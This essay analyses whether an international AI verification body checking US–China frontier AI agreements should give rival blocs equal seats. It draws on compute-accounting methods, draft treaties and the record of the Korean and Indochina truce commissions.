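# Whether a Bloc-Balanced Membership Suits an AI Verification Body under US–China Rivalry

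## What an AI verification body would do, and what balanced membership means

An AI verification body, or inspectorate, would be an international organisation that checks whether states keep an agreement on developing or using advanced AI. None exists as of December 2026. The idea comes from arms control, where inspectors compare the missiles or nuclear material a government has declared with what they find on site. AI inspectors would do the same with computer chips, data centres and the models that companies train in them. An agreement would probably cover only frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. In practice, that means the United States and China. American and Chinese companies make the world's most powerful models, with China slightly behind, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

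Neither Washington nor Beijing would readily admit inspectors whom the other controls. One answer is bloc-balanced membership, which gives each rival camp the same number of seats in the body, with or without seats for states in neither camp. For AI, the members would be American-aligned states, Chinese-aligned states, and nonaligned states, which belong to neither camp and are acceptable to both. Diplomats set up commissions on roughly this pattern three times during the Cold War to supervise truces in Korea and Indochina.

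### What there would be to check

An AI verification body would most obviously count compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI systems. Frontier models need tens of thousands of specialised chips, and the buildings that house them are hard to hide. Each state would first declare the location and power draw of its large data centres, and the type and number of chips in each. Inspectors would then visit the sites to check that the declaration is correct. Checking that it is complete is harder, because a state that meant to cheat would leave its secret site off the list. Somebody would then have to decide whether a suspicion is strong enough to justify a visit.

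Inspectors could track a country's chips through accounting. The stock at the end of a year should equal the stock at the start, plus chips made and imported, minus chips exported and scrapped, and any gap would need explaining. Current trade complicates this calculation. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that China may buy under American licence, but Chinese buyers order few of them while they build up their own chip industry, as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An inspectorate that relied on American export records would miss the chips that China makes for itself. Chinese organisations also rent computing power in overseas data centres, a practice that the US Commerce Department moved to restrict on 16 November. If a Chinese company trains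 a model on rented chips in a third country, an inventory of chips in China would not include them. Inspectors would need access to that country's data centres, or the agreement would have to count compute by user instead of by location. Both options require the host state's cooperation.

Lawmakers who want a single number have tended to choose the size of the training run. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetical operations. The calculation is simple:

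operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × fraction of that speed achieved × seconds of training

A training run on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, uses about 3 × 10^26 operations if the chips run at 40 per cent of full speed for 90 days. Inspectors could count the chips and, with access to the logs, time the run. They would have more trouble with a run split between several sites, and still more with distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one and so gets some of its capability with much less compute. On 8 September three US government agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models, a charge that China called groundless. Inspectors enforcing only a ceiling on training compute would not catch the practice, if it is happening.

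Checking agreed safety tests would be the least mechanical of the tasks. OpenAI proposed on 30 November that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, starting with whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company suggested common benchmarks based partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Inspectors could watch or repeat such tests, but they would need to confirm that the model tested is the one the company actually uses, and someone would still have to judge whether the result is good enough.

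The composition of the body matters more as an agreement moves from counting hardware towards judging models. Two inspectors who count the racks in the same hall should get the same number whatever their nationality. But two competent people might disagree in good faith about whether a developer can "reliably" monitor a model, and two governments will have further reasons to disagree.

### Why rivals would want the checks

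A developer that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. In September OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models while it worked on safety and security, and it now cites the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, as Anews reported. The problem is worse between states. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called for a slowdown in an essay of 12 September, in which he also wrote that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger". Anyone who holds both views needs to know that China is slowing too. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) starts from the same difficulty, but it is a layman's overview of other people's research and carries little weight as evidence.

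A small model, with invented numbers, shows how good the checks would have to be. Let R be the value to each side of mutual restraint, P the value of an open race, and T the value of racing in secret while the other side holds back, where T is greater than R and R is greater than P. Suppose that the other side discovers cheating with probability p and then resumes the race. Cheating is worth (1 − p)T + pP, so restraint is at least as good a choice when

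p ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 10, R = 6 and P = 2, an even chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating. If a secret lead (T) were worth 50, the chance would have to be about 92 per cent. People who expect superintelligence to be decisive will put T very high.

Satellites and spies also raise p, and both powers have them. An inspectorate adds an official finding that a party has or has not broken the agreement, which other states can cite and the accused might find awkward to dismiss. The finding has this effect only if the accused and its friends already had some reason to trust the body.

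None of this shows that either government wants inspectors. Bessent argued in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. A limit that preserved the current ranking would favour the United States, and inspections cannot fix an agreement that one party has come to regret.

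### Five design choices

Arguments about balance tend to run together five decisions that the drafters of an agreement could take separately.

Bloc balance, strictly speaking, concerns only who sits on the governing commission, the group of states that receives the inspectors' reports and issues findings. This includes who picks the members. Each bloc may name its own, or both may have to agree on every member. A state acceptable to both rivals is likely to be a different kind of state from one nominated by a single rival.

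Staffing the inspection teams is a separate decision from choosing the commission's members. The members can lend their own officers, so that every team includes someone from each camp, or the organisation can employ professional international staff who may not take instructions from governments. A balanced commission can oversee professional inspectors, and evidence that mixed teams quarrelled in the field does not show that a mixed commission must also quarrel.

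Suppose each camp has k seats, the nonaligned states have n seats, and each camp votes as a block. When the camps oppose each other, their votes cancel out and the nonaligned members decide. To win a simple majority, a camp needs more than n/2 of the nonaligned votes, whatever the value of k. If n is zero, every contested vote is a tie. If n is one, a single government decides every contested case, and both camps are likely to lobby it heavily. A unanimity rule removes the nonaligned members' deciding power and gives every member a veto.

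Access covers where inspectors may go and how much they may see there, and it limits what a commission can find, however well its membership is chosen. Inspectors might be allowed to visit only declared sites on agreed dates, or any site at short notice. Inside a data centre, they might count racks, read power and network logs, or examine code and model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Companies guard weights as trade secrets, and both governments have military reasons to keep them from foreigners.

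The last element is the default rule, which determines what happens when the members cannot agree. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection, which a member state requests on suspicion, goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's Executive Council vote within twelve hours to stop it. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, an on-site inspection needs 30 votes in favour on a council of 51. An evenly split council would therefore let a chemical inspection proceed but block a nuclear one. The same balance of members can produce deadlock or avoid it, depending on whether inspections need a vote to approve them or a vote to stop them.

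### Three Cold War precedents

The Korean commission's formal name was the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission. Three International Commissions for Supervision and Control followed in Indochina a year later, one each for Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. The International Commission of Control and Supervision took over in Vietnam in 1973.

| Body | Dates | Members | Who chose them | Even or odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
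| Korean commission | From 1953; a remnant still exists | Sweden, Switzerland, Poland, Czechoslovakia | The United Nations Command named the first two, the North Korean and Chinese commanders the others | Even (4) |
| Indochina commissions | From 1954; to 1969 in Cambodia, 1973 in Vietnam, 1974 in Laos | India (chair), Canada, Poland | The powers at the Geneva Conference, jointly | Odd (3) |
| 1973 Vietnam commission | 1973–1975 | Canada (Iran replaced it in 1973), Hungary, Indonesia, Poland | The parties to the Paris Agreement, jointly | Even (4) |

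The Korean armistice's drafters defined a neutral nation as one whose combatant forces had not taken part in the fighting in Korea, so two communist governments qualified. Sweden and Switzerland were also neutral in the ordinary sense, but the United Nations Command had chosen them for the seats it filled. Only the Indochina design gave a nonaligned state, India, the deciding vote between a Western member and a communist one.

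The comparison with AI has clear limits. These commissions watched soldiers and weapons, often at named ports and crossings, after the warring parties had agreed to stop fighting. They did not judge a technology that changes from month to month, and their members did not supervise the superpowers' own laboratories. The three cases are much better as evidence of how governments behave when they share a commission with their rivals' friends.

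### Where US–China diplomacy stands in December 2026

So far Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk and to warn each other. They have not agreed to inspect anything.

When Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, the two governments discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. On 20 September Bessent said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The leaders accepted both ideas at their Washington summit a few days later. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported, from the White House fact sheet, that a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" would discuss risks and benefits and meet again by November, and that the two sides would open a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's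 preferred term for AI. The Chinese foreign ministry used the ordinary term when it described the same two outcomes, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. It remained unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other.

The channel requires little of either party, which helps to explain why they could agree on it. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that the two sides need only acknowledge shared vulnerabilities, without first establishing strategic mutual trust. Inspection would require much more of them, because inspectors look at things a government might prefer to keep to itself, whereas a hotline carries only what the government chooses to send. Even hotlines between the two capitals have not always worked. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in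 Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

Bessent went a little further in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and he warned against illusions about their differences. Of the proposals under discussion, this exchange comes closest to the work of an inspectorate, because the two sides must agree on a test before anyone can check it. But it would leave each government to decide whether to test its own companies' models.

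Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, the second and final day of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Earlier that day, Trump had told the assembled leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI that always remains under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two positions. They differ in tone, but neither leader's statement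 commits his country to accepting inspectors.

The summit did yield one substantive rule, at least orally. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The governments have yet to say what counts as a major military action or how much human participation is enough, so an inspector would have no definite standard for judging their conduct.

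They also disagree about where rules should come from. The Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that China upholds the United Nations' role "as the main channel" of AI governance and promised to keep up the bilateral dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported Bessent's suggestion that the dialogue could cover protocols for responding to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. A small commission of states chosen by the two camps would match neither government's stated preference. Trump's objection seems to apply to any standing body that includes third states, and Beijing could reasonably ask why such a body should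 be outside the UN. The commission might still serve as a compromise, and the Cold War commissions were also outside the UN, but no official on either side has publicly proposed one.

In the newest initiative, Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's coming presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to reach an AI safety "pact" at its summit in Manchester next November, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. Few people know what form the pact would take, and it would need American and Chinese approval. Burnham will probably not make any substantial move when he takes over the presidency in Miami this month. Trump and Xi are due to meet there on 14 and 15 December, for the fourth time this year, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Kyle Chan, a fellow at the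 Brookings Institution in Washington, told The Straits Times before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

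## The case for balance: rivals admit inspectors they helped choose

The case for balance starts from the risks a government takes when it opens a secret site to foreigners. Inspectors at a Chinese data centre that does military work might steal secrets. They might also misread or fabricate a log and report a violation that never happened, and Washington could use their report to justify sanctions or a return to open racing. China could deny the charge, but outsiders could not tell who was right. An American laboratory would run the same risk if Beijing controlled the inspectors.

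If the team includes an inspector whom China trusts, that inspector sees the same racks and reads the same logs as everyone else, so Beijing learns at once whether a charge is false and has a witness who can tell other governments. If a finding needs the agreement of the state that sent the inspector, that state can also stop a fabricated charge from becoming official. The United States gets the same protection at its own sites. Neither government has to trust the other, or believe that anyone on the body is impartial, because each relies on inspectors from friendly states to watch the rest. Soviet negotiators followed similar reasoning in 1961, when they demanded three joint administrators for a nuclear test ban instead of one.

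A friendly inspector gives a state much less protection against spying. A balanced team at a Chinese site always includes an American-aligned inspector, and a Chinese-aligned colleague cannot undo what that inspector learns. So balance makes limits on access more necessary. The Korean armistice, which The World and Japan Database reproduces as *Agreement between the Commander-in-Chief, United Nations Command, on the one hand* (1953), included such a limit. It let inspectors examine aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition closely enough to tell whether either side was bringing in reinforcements, but barred them from examining "secret designs or characteristics". Negotiators would find this line harder to draw in a data centre, because the logs that would reveal a forbidden training run may also reveal how a company trains its models.

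### How the rivals chose the members

The Korean commission was a substitute for mutual inspection, which the communist side had refused. In late 1951 the United Nations Command, the American-led force defending South Korea, wanted both armies to inspect each other without restriction, so that neither could secretly build up its weapons. The communist side objected vehemently, according to *Die Schweiz und die NNSC* (Zala, Steiner and Bär 2023), a collection of Swiss diplomatic documents with a historical introduction. On 3 December the communist side proposed that states neutral in the war carry out inspections, but only at agreed ports of entry, through which both armies would promise to move all their troops and equipment. The United Nations Command accepted.

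The United Nations Command then nominated Sweden, Norway and Switzerland, and in February 1952 the northern side nominated Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had not officially sent combat troops to Korea, but the Command would not accept it as a neutral. In May the northern side dropped the Soviet Union and the Command dropped Norway, which left two states each. The dispute had lasted about three months. Negotiators took another fourteen to conclude the armistice, and spent much of that time negotiating over prisoners of war who did not want to go home.

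The final text protected the balance in detail. The commission could act only when equal numbers of members from each side's two nominated states were present, so either pair could stop its work by staying away. Each inspection team had at least four officers, half from each pair, and even a two-person sub-team needed one from each. The opposing armies split the costs equally.

Switzerland's nomination called its neutrality into question before it had inspected anything. Max Petitpierre, the Swiss foreign minister, told his colleagues in August 1952 that the Swiss had become the neutrals of the United States and the UN, and therefore of a party to the war. The cabinet agreed to serve only if the other states treated Switzerland as an impartial member. It made its final decision on 13 June 1953, the last of the four governments to do so. A state that values its neutrality may dislike holding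 a seat that belongs to one side, even if it would judge the evidence fairly.

In Indochina, one side went further and helped choose its opponents' representative. The conference first considered Belgium for the Western seat on a commission with communist Poland and nonaligned India, but the Chinese and Vietnamese would not accept a colonial power, according to Legion Magazine's *The peacemakers*. Canada was invited instead. The invitation surprised Ottawa and came at China's suggestion, according to the Government of Canada's *International Commissions for Supervision and Control (ICSC)*. The West could still trust Canada because it belonged to NATO.

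The right to refuse the other side's candidates seems to have mattered about as much as the right to name one's own. The same would probably be true for AI. Washington might refuse Russia as a Chinese-aligned member, and Beijing might refuse an American ally with close intelligence ties to Washington. These refusals would push each side to nominate countries less committed to it, which might improve the inspections more than equal numbers of members would.

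### Signing, admitting and believing

A government can accept an inspectorate in three degrees, and a body that achieves the lowest may still fail at the others.

The lowest level of acceptance is signing the agreement that creates the body. A signature shows that the government preferred this arrangement to no agreement on the day it signed, though it may have expected the inspections to be weak.

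The next degree of acceptance is to admit the inspectors. They must reach the sites they ask to see soon enough to find what was there, and keep reaching them after relations between the parties sour. Both sides in Korea signed the armistice in 1953, but by February 1954 North Korea had stopped allowing investigations at its ports of entry. The consent argument is mainly about this degree of acceptance, so what hosts did when inspectors arrived is a better test of balance than the number of agreements it helped to conclude.

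The most demanding requirement is that governments believe the findings. A government shows very little belief by applauding a finding against its rival. It shows more if the body finds against the government itself or one of its friends, and the government then corrects the violation or at least stops disputing the facts. Third states also need to believe the findings, because they may have to decide whether to join in sanctions.

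A balanced body would issue a few findings that everybody believed and leave many cases open. A member aligned with the accused party would seldom endorse a charge, but its endorsement would be very strong evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese-aligned member would endorse 20 per cent of true charges against China and 1 per cent of false ones. Its endorsement would multiply the odds that China is guilty by twenty. If an American-aligned member would endorse 95 per cent of true charges and half of the false ones, its endorsement would not quite double those odds. The Chinese-aligned member's refusal would be weak evidence of innocence, since it would lower the odds of guilt by only about a fifth.

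### The friend who shields a violator

A member who can block a false charge can usually block a true one too. Other members cannot easily tell which is happening, because in both cases the member will say that the evidence is not good enough. A violator might even prefer a balanced body to none, because it could cite the inspections as proof of good behaviour while an ally on the commission blocked any finding of a violation.

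In the previous section's model of mutual restraint, a 50 per cent chance of discovery was enough to deter cheating under the first set of payoffs. Suppose that inspectors would detect 80 per cent of cheating, but the cheater's friend would endorse the finding in only half of those cases. Only 40 per cent of cheating would then lead to an official finding, which is too little to deter it.

But the other side does not need an official finding to resume the race. An inspector friendly to it was on the same team and saw the same evidence. If that inspector can report home, the chance of discovery is still 80 per cent and the agreement still deters. The Korean armistice allowed for this. An inspector who disagreed with the team could file a separate report, though it counted as "informational only". The commission had to forward team reports to the opposing armies without waiting to evaluate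 them, and any of its members could communicate directly with the armies' representatives. The Government of Canada notes that members of the Indochina teams could also submit minority reports.

A veto over findings is therefore much less harmful than a veto over visits. If the cheater's ally can block half of the visits that would have exposed the cheating, nobody sees the evidence, and the chance of discovery falls to 40 per cent. Drafters could let the ally contest what a visit showed without letting it block the visit. In Korea, the senior representative of either army could request an inspection at the site of a reported violation and could call out up to half of the mobile teams. The armistice required the commission to carry out these investigations without delay, so its communist members had no right to refuse one, though no rule could force a host to let the inspectors in.

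Defenders of balance reply that rivals would not accept a body without a friend on it, and that a flawed inspectorate is better than none. Korea gives this some support. The northern side refused mutual inspection and then proposed neutral inspection itself. Swiss officials later called the commission an essential precondition for the armistice, in a document that Zala and colleagues quote, but they were explaining why Switzerland could not withdraw and so had reason to stress the commission's importance.

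Balance was part of a deal that both sides in Korea signed, but the case does not show that balance secured their consent. The northern proposal both replaced the inspectors and confined them to a few ports. North Korea and China may have accepted the plan because of the limit on ports and cared less about who the inspectors were. The negotiators also could not easily have turned to UN staff, because one of the two armies was fighting under the UN flag.

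### Membership in published AI proposals

Published AI proposals deal with the problem in very different ways, and the one that follows the consent argument furthest leaves out third states almost entirely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt work towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty's Executive Council would at first have two members, the United States and China, which could add others later and meanwhile invite chosen states to join debates without a vote. All proactive decisions would need consensus. The council would appoint the head of a technical body that tracks chips and coordinates inspections, and either country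 could veto that body's decisions.

The same arrangement would extend to the data centres. Training runs of more than 10^24 operations would be illegal. Any run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors present at the facility, and either side could refuse. This would apply in every member country, so a French laboratory would need both signatures for a run far below the European Union's threshold for systemic risk.

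Under this double veto, deadlock has opposite effects at the two levels. When the inspectors disagree about a training run, the run does not start, so deadlock favours caution. But the council would also approve challenge inspections. If these need consensus, as Article III seems to require, a suspected government could block inspections of its own sites by withholding its vote. Scher and colleagues reduce this problem by having the United States and China also verify compliance themselves, including through intelligence gathering. A government that learned of a violation this way could act without the council, but it would have no joint finding to show other states.

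*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares much of its wording with the MIRI text but has nearly opposite rules for its governing council. Five of the fifteen seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected states, with attention to geography. A majority could approve a challenge inspection. If all fifteen voted and the permanent members split along their usual lines, the United States, Britain and France would need five of the ten elected members to send inspectors to a Chinese site. China and Russia would need six to send them to an American one. Neither the United States nor China could block an inspection alone, which makes the inspections stronger and the treaty harder to sign. The two drafts also differ on what happens when the agency does not respond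 to a proposed training run. Under the book's version, the run may go ahead after thirty days unless the agency asks for more time.

The two texts are very similar but differ on membership, which suggests that AI researchers have settled little about it. Both draw heavily on nuclear and chemical treaties, and neither adopts the Cold War pattern of equal representation for two blocs, with neutral members between them.

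In May 2026, OpenAI suggested an American-led body with China as a member. The consent argument counts against this proposal more than against either draft treaty, because China would be inviting inspectors from an organisation led by its main rival. Membership would reassure Beijing only if it came with a say in who the inspectors were and what they could report.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024), a researcher at Cambridge, grants that a forum with all the leading AI states could reduce the risk that one undercuts the others on safety. He thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely because of the general antagonism between the two powers, Chinese objections to American controls on chip exports, and American and allied fears of Chinese espionage. Of these obstacles, a balanced membership addresses only the antagonism.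 It would do nothing about the export controls, and it would make the espionage problem worse if Chinese-aligned inspectors gained access to American laboratories.

Belfield also sees an advantage in leaving China out. The allies control the supply of the most advanced chips and could sell them only to states that accept the agency's rules. That gives them leverage over countries that need the chips and cannot buy them elsewhere, but less over China, whose companies already order few of the American chips they may legally buy. An allied agency might well raise standards among its members, who could set it up without China's consent. But its inspectors would never enter a Chinese data centre, so it could not verify a limit that the US and China had agreed to.

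### A nine-seat inspectorate

No government has proposed a three-bloc AI inspectorate. The version below combines parts of the Cold War commissions with the tasks of AI inspection, so that other designs can be compared with a specific one.

The commission evaluates the inspectors' reports and issues findings. It has nine seats, three each for American-aligned, Chinese-aligned and nonaligned states. The United States nominates the first group and China the second, and each may refuse the other's candidates. Both must approve every nonaligned member. The two powers have no seats on the commission. Much as the opposing Korean armies did, they meet in a separate joint committee, which receives the inspectors' reports and decides what to do about them.

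Each inspection team has six people, two from each group, with a nonaligned leader. It can split into two sub-teams of three for large sites. Legion Magazine describes teams of the same sizes in Vietnam, where fixed teams had two members from each of the three countries and mobile teams had one from each.

Suppose a team checks a declared data centre in China. Its members count the racks together and read the power and network logs, and the representatives of all three groups keep identical copies of the readings. The members may not take away code or model weights. The team writes one report, to which any member can add a dissent, and sends it to both governments the same day, before the commission has discussed it. A Chinese-aligned member can therefore dispute what the team found but cannot keep the American-aligned members from seeing it or telling Washington. Either government can also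 demand a visit to a suspected undeclared site without a vote, as long as that government uses no more than half of the mobile teams.

Such a body would need many specialists. If each power had 20 large sites and the agreement required inspectors at all of them around the clock, six-person teams in three shifts would take 720 people, or 240 from each group, not counting cover for leave and illness. The 1973 Vietnam commission had 1,160 personnel, so a body of that size has precedent. But these inspectors would be harder to find, because most officers can learn to watch a port and far fewer people can tell from a network log whether a cluster is training a model or only running one. The camps would have to find them mostly outside the United States and China, and some might have worked for the companies they were inspecting.

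Taiwan fits none of the three groups. It makes most of the world's AI chips, so an inspectorate that tracks chips from the factory onwards needs access there, but Beijing would not accept Taiwan as a member state. As a workaround, Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan's three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear watchdog, under which Taiwan already admits the agency's inspectors. A balanced AI inspectorate could copy this arrangement, but Taipei would then have to let Chinese-aligned inspectors into the factories on which its security partly depends.

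## The case against balance: the Korean commission, 1953–1957

The Korean commission first met on 1 August 1953, five days after the armistice. By April 1954 the head of its Swedish delegation, Paul Mohn, wanted to abolish it. American critics were harsher. Fred Iklé, a strategist who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the 1970s, called the commission "worse than useless" in *The Role of Emotions in International Negotiations*, because it could do nothing about North Korea's forbidden military build-up and yet inhibited the American response. If he is right, a failed inspectorate can be worse than none, because one party keeps to the agreed limit while its rival arms.

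Iklé argued that the commission was not neutral, because communist Poland and Czechoslovakia had half the votes, and that it did not supervise anything, because the North Koreans could easily block access. He also thought American negotiators had expected too much of it. They saw it as the guarantee of a hard-won peace and spent much less effort on the dividing line, which became the permanent border.

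Decades earlier, Iklé's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) had objected more generally to inspection, arguing that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. Those consequences might be hostile world opinion, a political reaction by the injured country, or military measures to restore the balance or go beyond it. He later summed up the problem as "after detection—what?", and *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) still treated this as the fundamental question about compliance. The question is awkward for a balanced commission because its main product is an official finding.

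Other Americans accused the communist members of active harm. The UN commander complained that they were using inspections for propaganda and intelligence, according to Joint Chiefs of Staff records published by the State Department. James Lee, a former adviser to the UN Command, wrote that they regularly vetoed inspections in the North while gathering intelligence in the South. Gabriel Jonsson's *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (2006) quotes him at length.

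### What the inspectors could see

The armistice barred both armies from bringing reinforcements into Korea. They could replace soldiers one for one, up to 35,000 a month. They could also replace worn-out aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition, piece for piece with the same type. All replacements had to pass through ten ports of entry, five on each side, which included railway stations, airfields and harbours. Both armies had to report what they brought in.

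Each of the four member countries sent one senior officer to the commission. It had twenty inspection teams, each split evenly between the two blocs. Ten teams were stationed at the ports. The other ten waited at Panmunjom, the commission's headquarters in the demilitarised zone, to investigate reported violations elsewhere.

Most of what is known about the teams in the North comes from Swedish and Swiss officers. *Peace-keeping in the Korean Peninsula* (Jonsson, 2009) collects their accounts. Inspectors had to give two hours' notice before checking a railway station. The station was usually empty when they arrived, although they could hear heavy rail traffic before and after the visit. If they did find a train and the Swedish or Swiss member asked to look inside, the Polish and Czechoslovak members refused, citing the stationmaster's assurance that it carried no military equipment.

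At Manpo, on the Chinese border, the team checked about four trains a week, and the loads always matched the North Korean declarations exactly. Mohn pointed out that the North could have reloaded the trains in a tunnel they passed through before reaching the station. A second railway bridge from China lay outside the inspection area. At Chongjin, mines blocked the harbour, but the railway was busy. The Polish and Czechoslovak members opposed inspecting the railway station there because it was not on the border. Sinanju had no traffic.

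In August 1953, Karl Axel Schön, a Swedish officer, set out on foot for Chongjin harbour with some colleagues. Their North Korean orderlies turned them back after a couple of hundred yards. When the team first visited the airfield, its hosts would not let it check whether there was a usable landing strip. The team told headquarters that it had nothing to report.

In the South, the inspectors at first saw much more, including original shipping documents. But they had too much to check, with 80 tons of goods arriving each day at Pusan alone, so they relied on random samples and the Command's own figures. A Swedish military textbook describes the southern reports as prompt and probably fair, but Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation in 1953, found the Command notoriously careless with its figures.

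The commission used only four of its ten mobile teams before the end of 1953. It then cut the number of teams to six at Switzerland's suggestion.

### Uiju airfield, October 1953

One of those mobile teams went to Uiju, an airfield near the Chinese border. The UN Command had intelligence that, after the armistice, North Korea had brought in jet fighters hidden in transport containers from China. On 12 October the Command asked the commission to investigate.

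The Polish and Czechoslovak members asked how such a transport could have been possible and refused to send a team. They argued that the accused side could reject an inspection, although the armistice gave it no such right. They also claimed that the request contained a formal error, but a check of the original wording showed that it did not. After several meetings the commission agreed to the inspection, and an eight-man team with assistants reached Uiju on 15 October. The delay had given the North three days to move or hide anything portable.

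At the airfield, the Swedish and Swiss members wanted to inspect everything to find out whether any aircraft had arrived since the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members asked to see only the containers. The commander said nothing had come in since 27 July, and his staff drove the team around for 25 minutes. The Swedes and Swiss saw well-camouflaged jets and propeller planes and asked to examine them, but their hosts said the planes were military secrets. The team also asked for the airfield's logbooks, which would have shown when each plane arrived, but the hosts said these were secret too. The hosts also would not let the team visit an area behind a hill.

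The members quarrelled for five days before the team toured the whole airfield on 21 October. The team found nothing new because it still could not examine the planes, logbooks or containers. It returned to Panmunjom on 28 October without knowing where the planes had come from.

The Czechoslovak members then proposed a joint report stating that the fighters had been at Uiju during the war. The Swedish and Swiss members refused, since only the logbooks could have cleared the North. The Polish and Czechoslovak members replied that the charge had concerned only containers. The commission sent no joint report to the opposing armies. Jonsson adds that the members had jointly concluded there was no violation, which is hard to reconcile with the Swedish and Swiss position on the logbooks.

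Time magazine reported in 1955 that American aircrews had photographed North Korea's airfields on the day of the armistice and found no jets based there. If that was correct, any jet at Uiju in October had arrived illegally. But because the United States was the accuser, Poland and Czechoslovakia were unlikely to accept its photographs as proof.

Gottfried Weilenmann, a Swiss member, thought the visit had at least shown the North how attentive the Swedes and Swiss were, but it did not lead to others. Between 29 November 1953 and 12 February 1954, the Polish and Czechoslovak members blocked six requests for mobile inspections in the North with 2–2 votes. On 12 February the northern side announced that it would no longer allow investigations based on what it called defamatory accusations. Five days later, Mohn asked the commission whether a side now had to admit a violation before a team could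 investigate it.

### The end of the inspections and of the arms limit

The UN Command imposed similar restrictions in the South on 14 April 1954. It stopped showing inspectors original documents and made them apply before they could check troop rotations or replacement weapons. Around New Year 1955 the South Korean police chief encouraged the Polish and Czechoslovak members to leave the country "peacefully", since he could not guarantee their safety. Sweden and Switzerland also wanted to give up the task but would not withdraw on American terms, because they feared damaging their relations with China and the Soviet Union. By September 1955 only six of the ten fixed teams remained.

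On 31 May 1956 the Command announced that it was suspending inspections in the South. To justify the decision, it said that the North had submitted 162 reports on combat material, none of which mentioned aircraft, while the Command had submitted 1,969 over the same period. The twelve-to-one ratio does not prove that the North was cheating, because an army that ships more also has more to report. The lack of any reports of aircraft would be stronger evidence if jets had arrived. The State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises a report to the United Nations in which the Command's side described the suspension as a "remedial step" by one party to a contract that the other had broken.

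The final order reached the commission on the evening of 8 June and took effect the next day. The members met after midnight and agreed unanimously to withdraw all the teams, including those in the North, which were back in Panmunjom by 12 June. From then on the commission compiled statistics from whatever the two armies chose to report.

The ban on new weapons lasted a year longer than the inspections. On 21 June 1957 an American general told the northern side at Panmunjom that the Command no longer felt bound by it. Time's *The End of 13D*, named after the paragraph containing the ban, justified the decision by citing railway lines that the North had built around the ports of entry. But the United States had other reasons too. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had said in May that it would bring atomic warheads to South Korea. The South Korean scholar Kim Bo-Young believes that the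 Command had suspended inspections the year before partly to prepare for such weapons.

### Was the even split to blame?

If Sweden and Switzerland had held all four seats, the obstruction would have been more obvious, but the inspectors would not have seen much more. The commission would have approved the Uiju visit at once, and the six later requests as well. North Korea would have had to refuse each one itself instead of relying on Polish and Czechoslovak votes. The commission could also have reported that the North was withholding the logbooks, but it still could not have opened them, and trains could still have crossed the uninspected bridge near Manpo.

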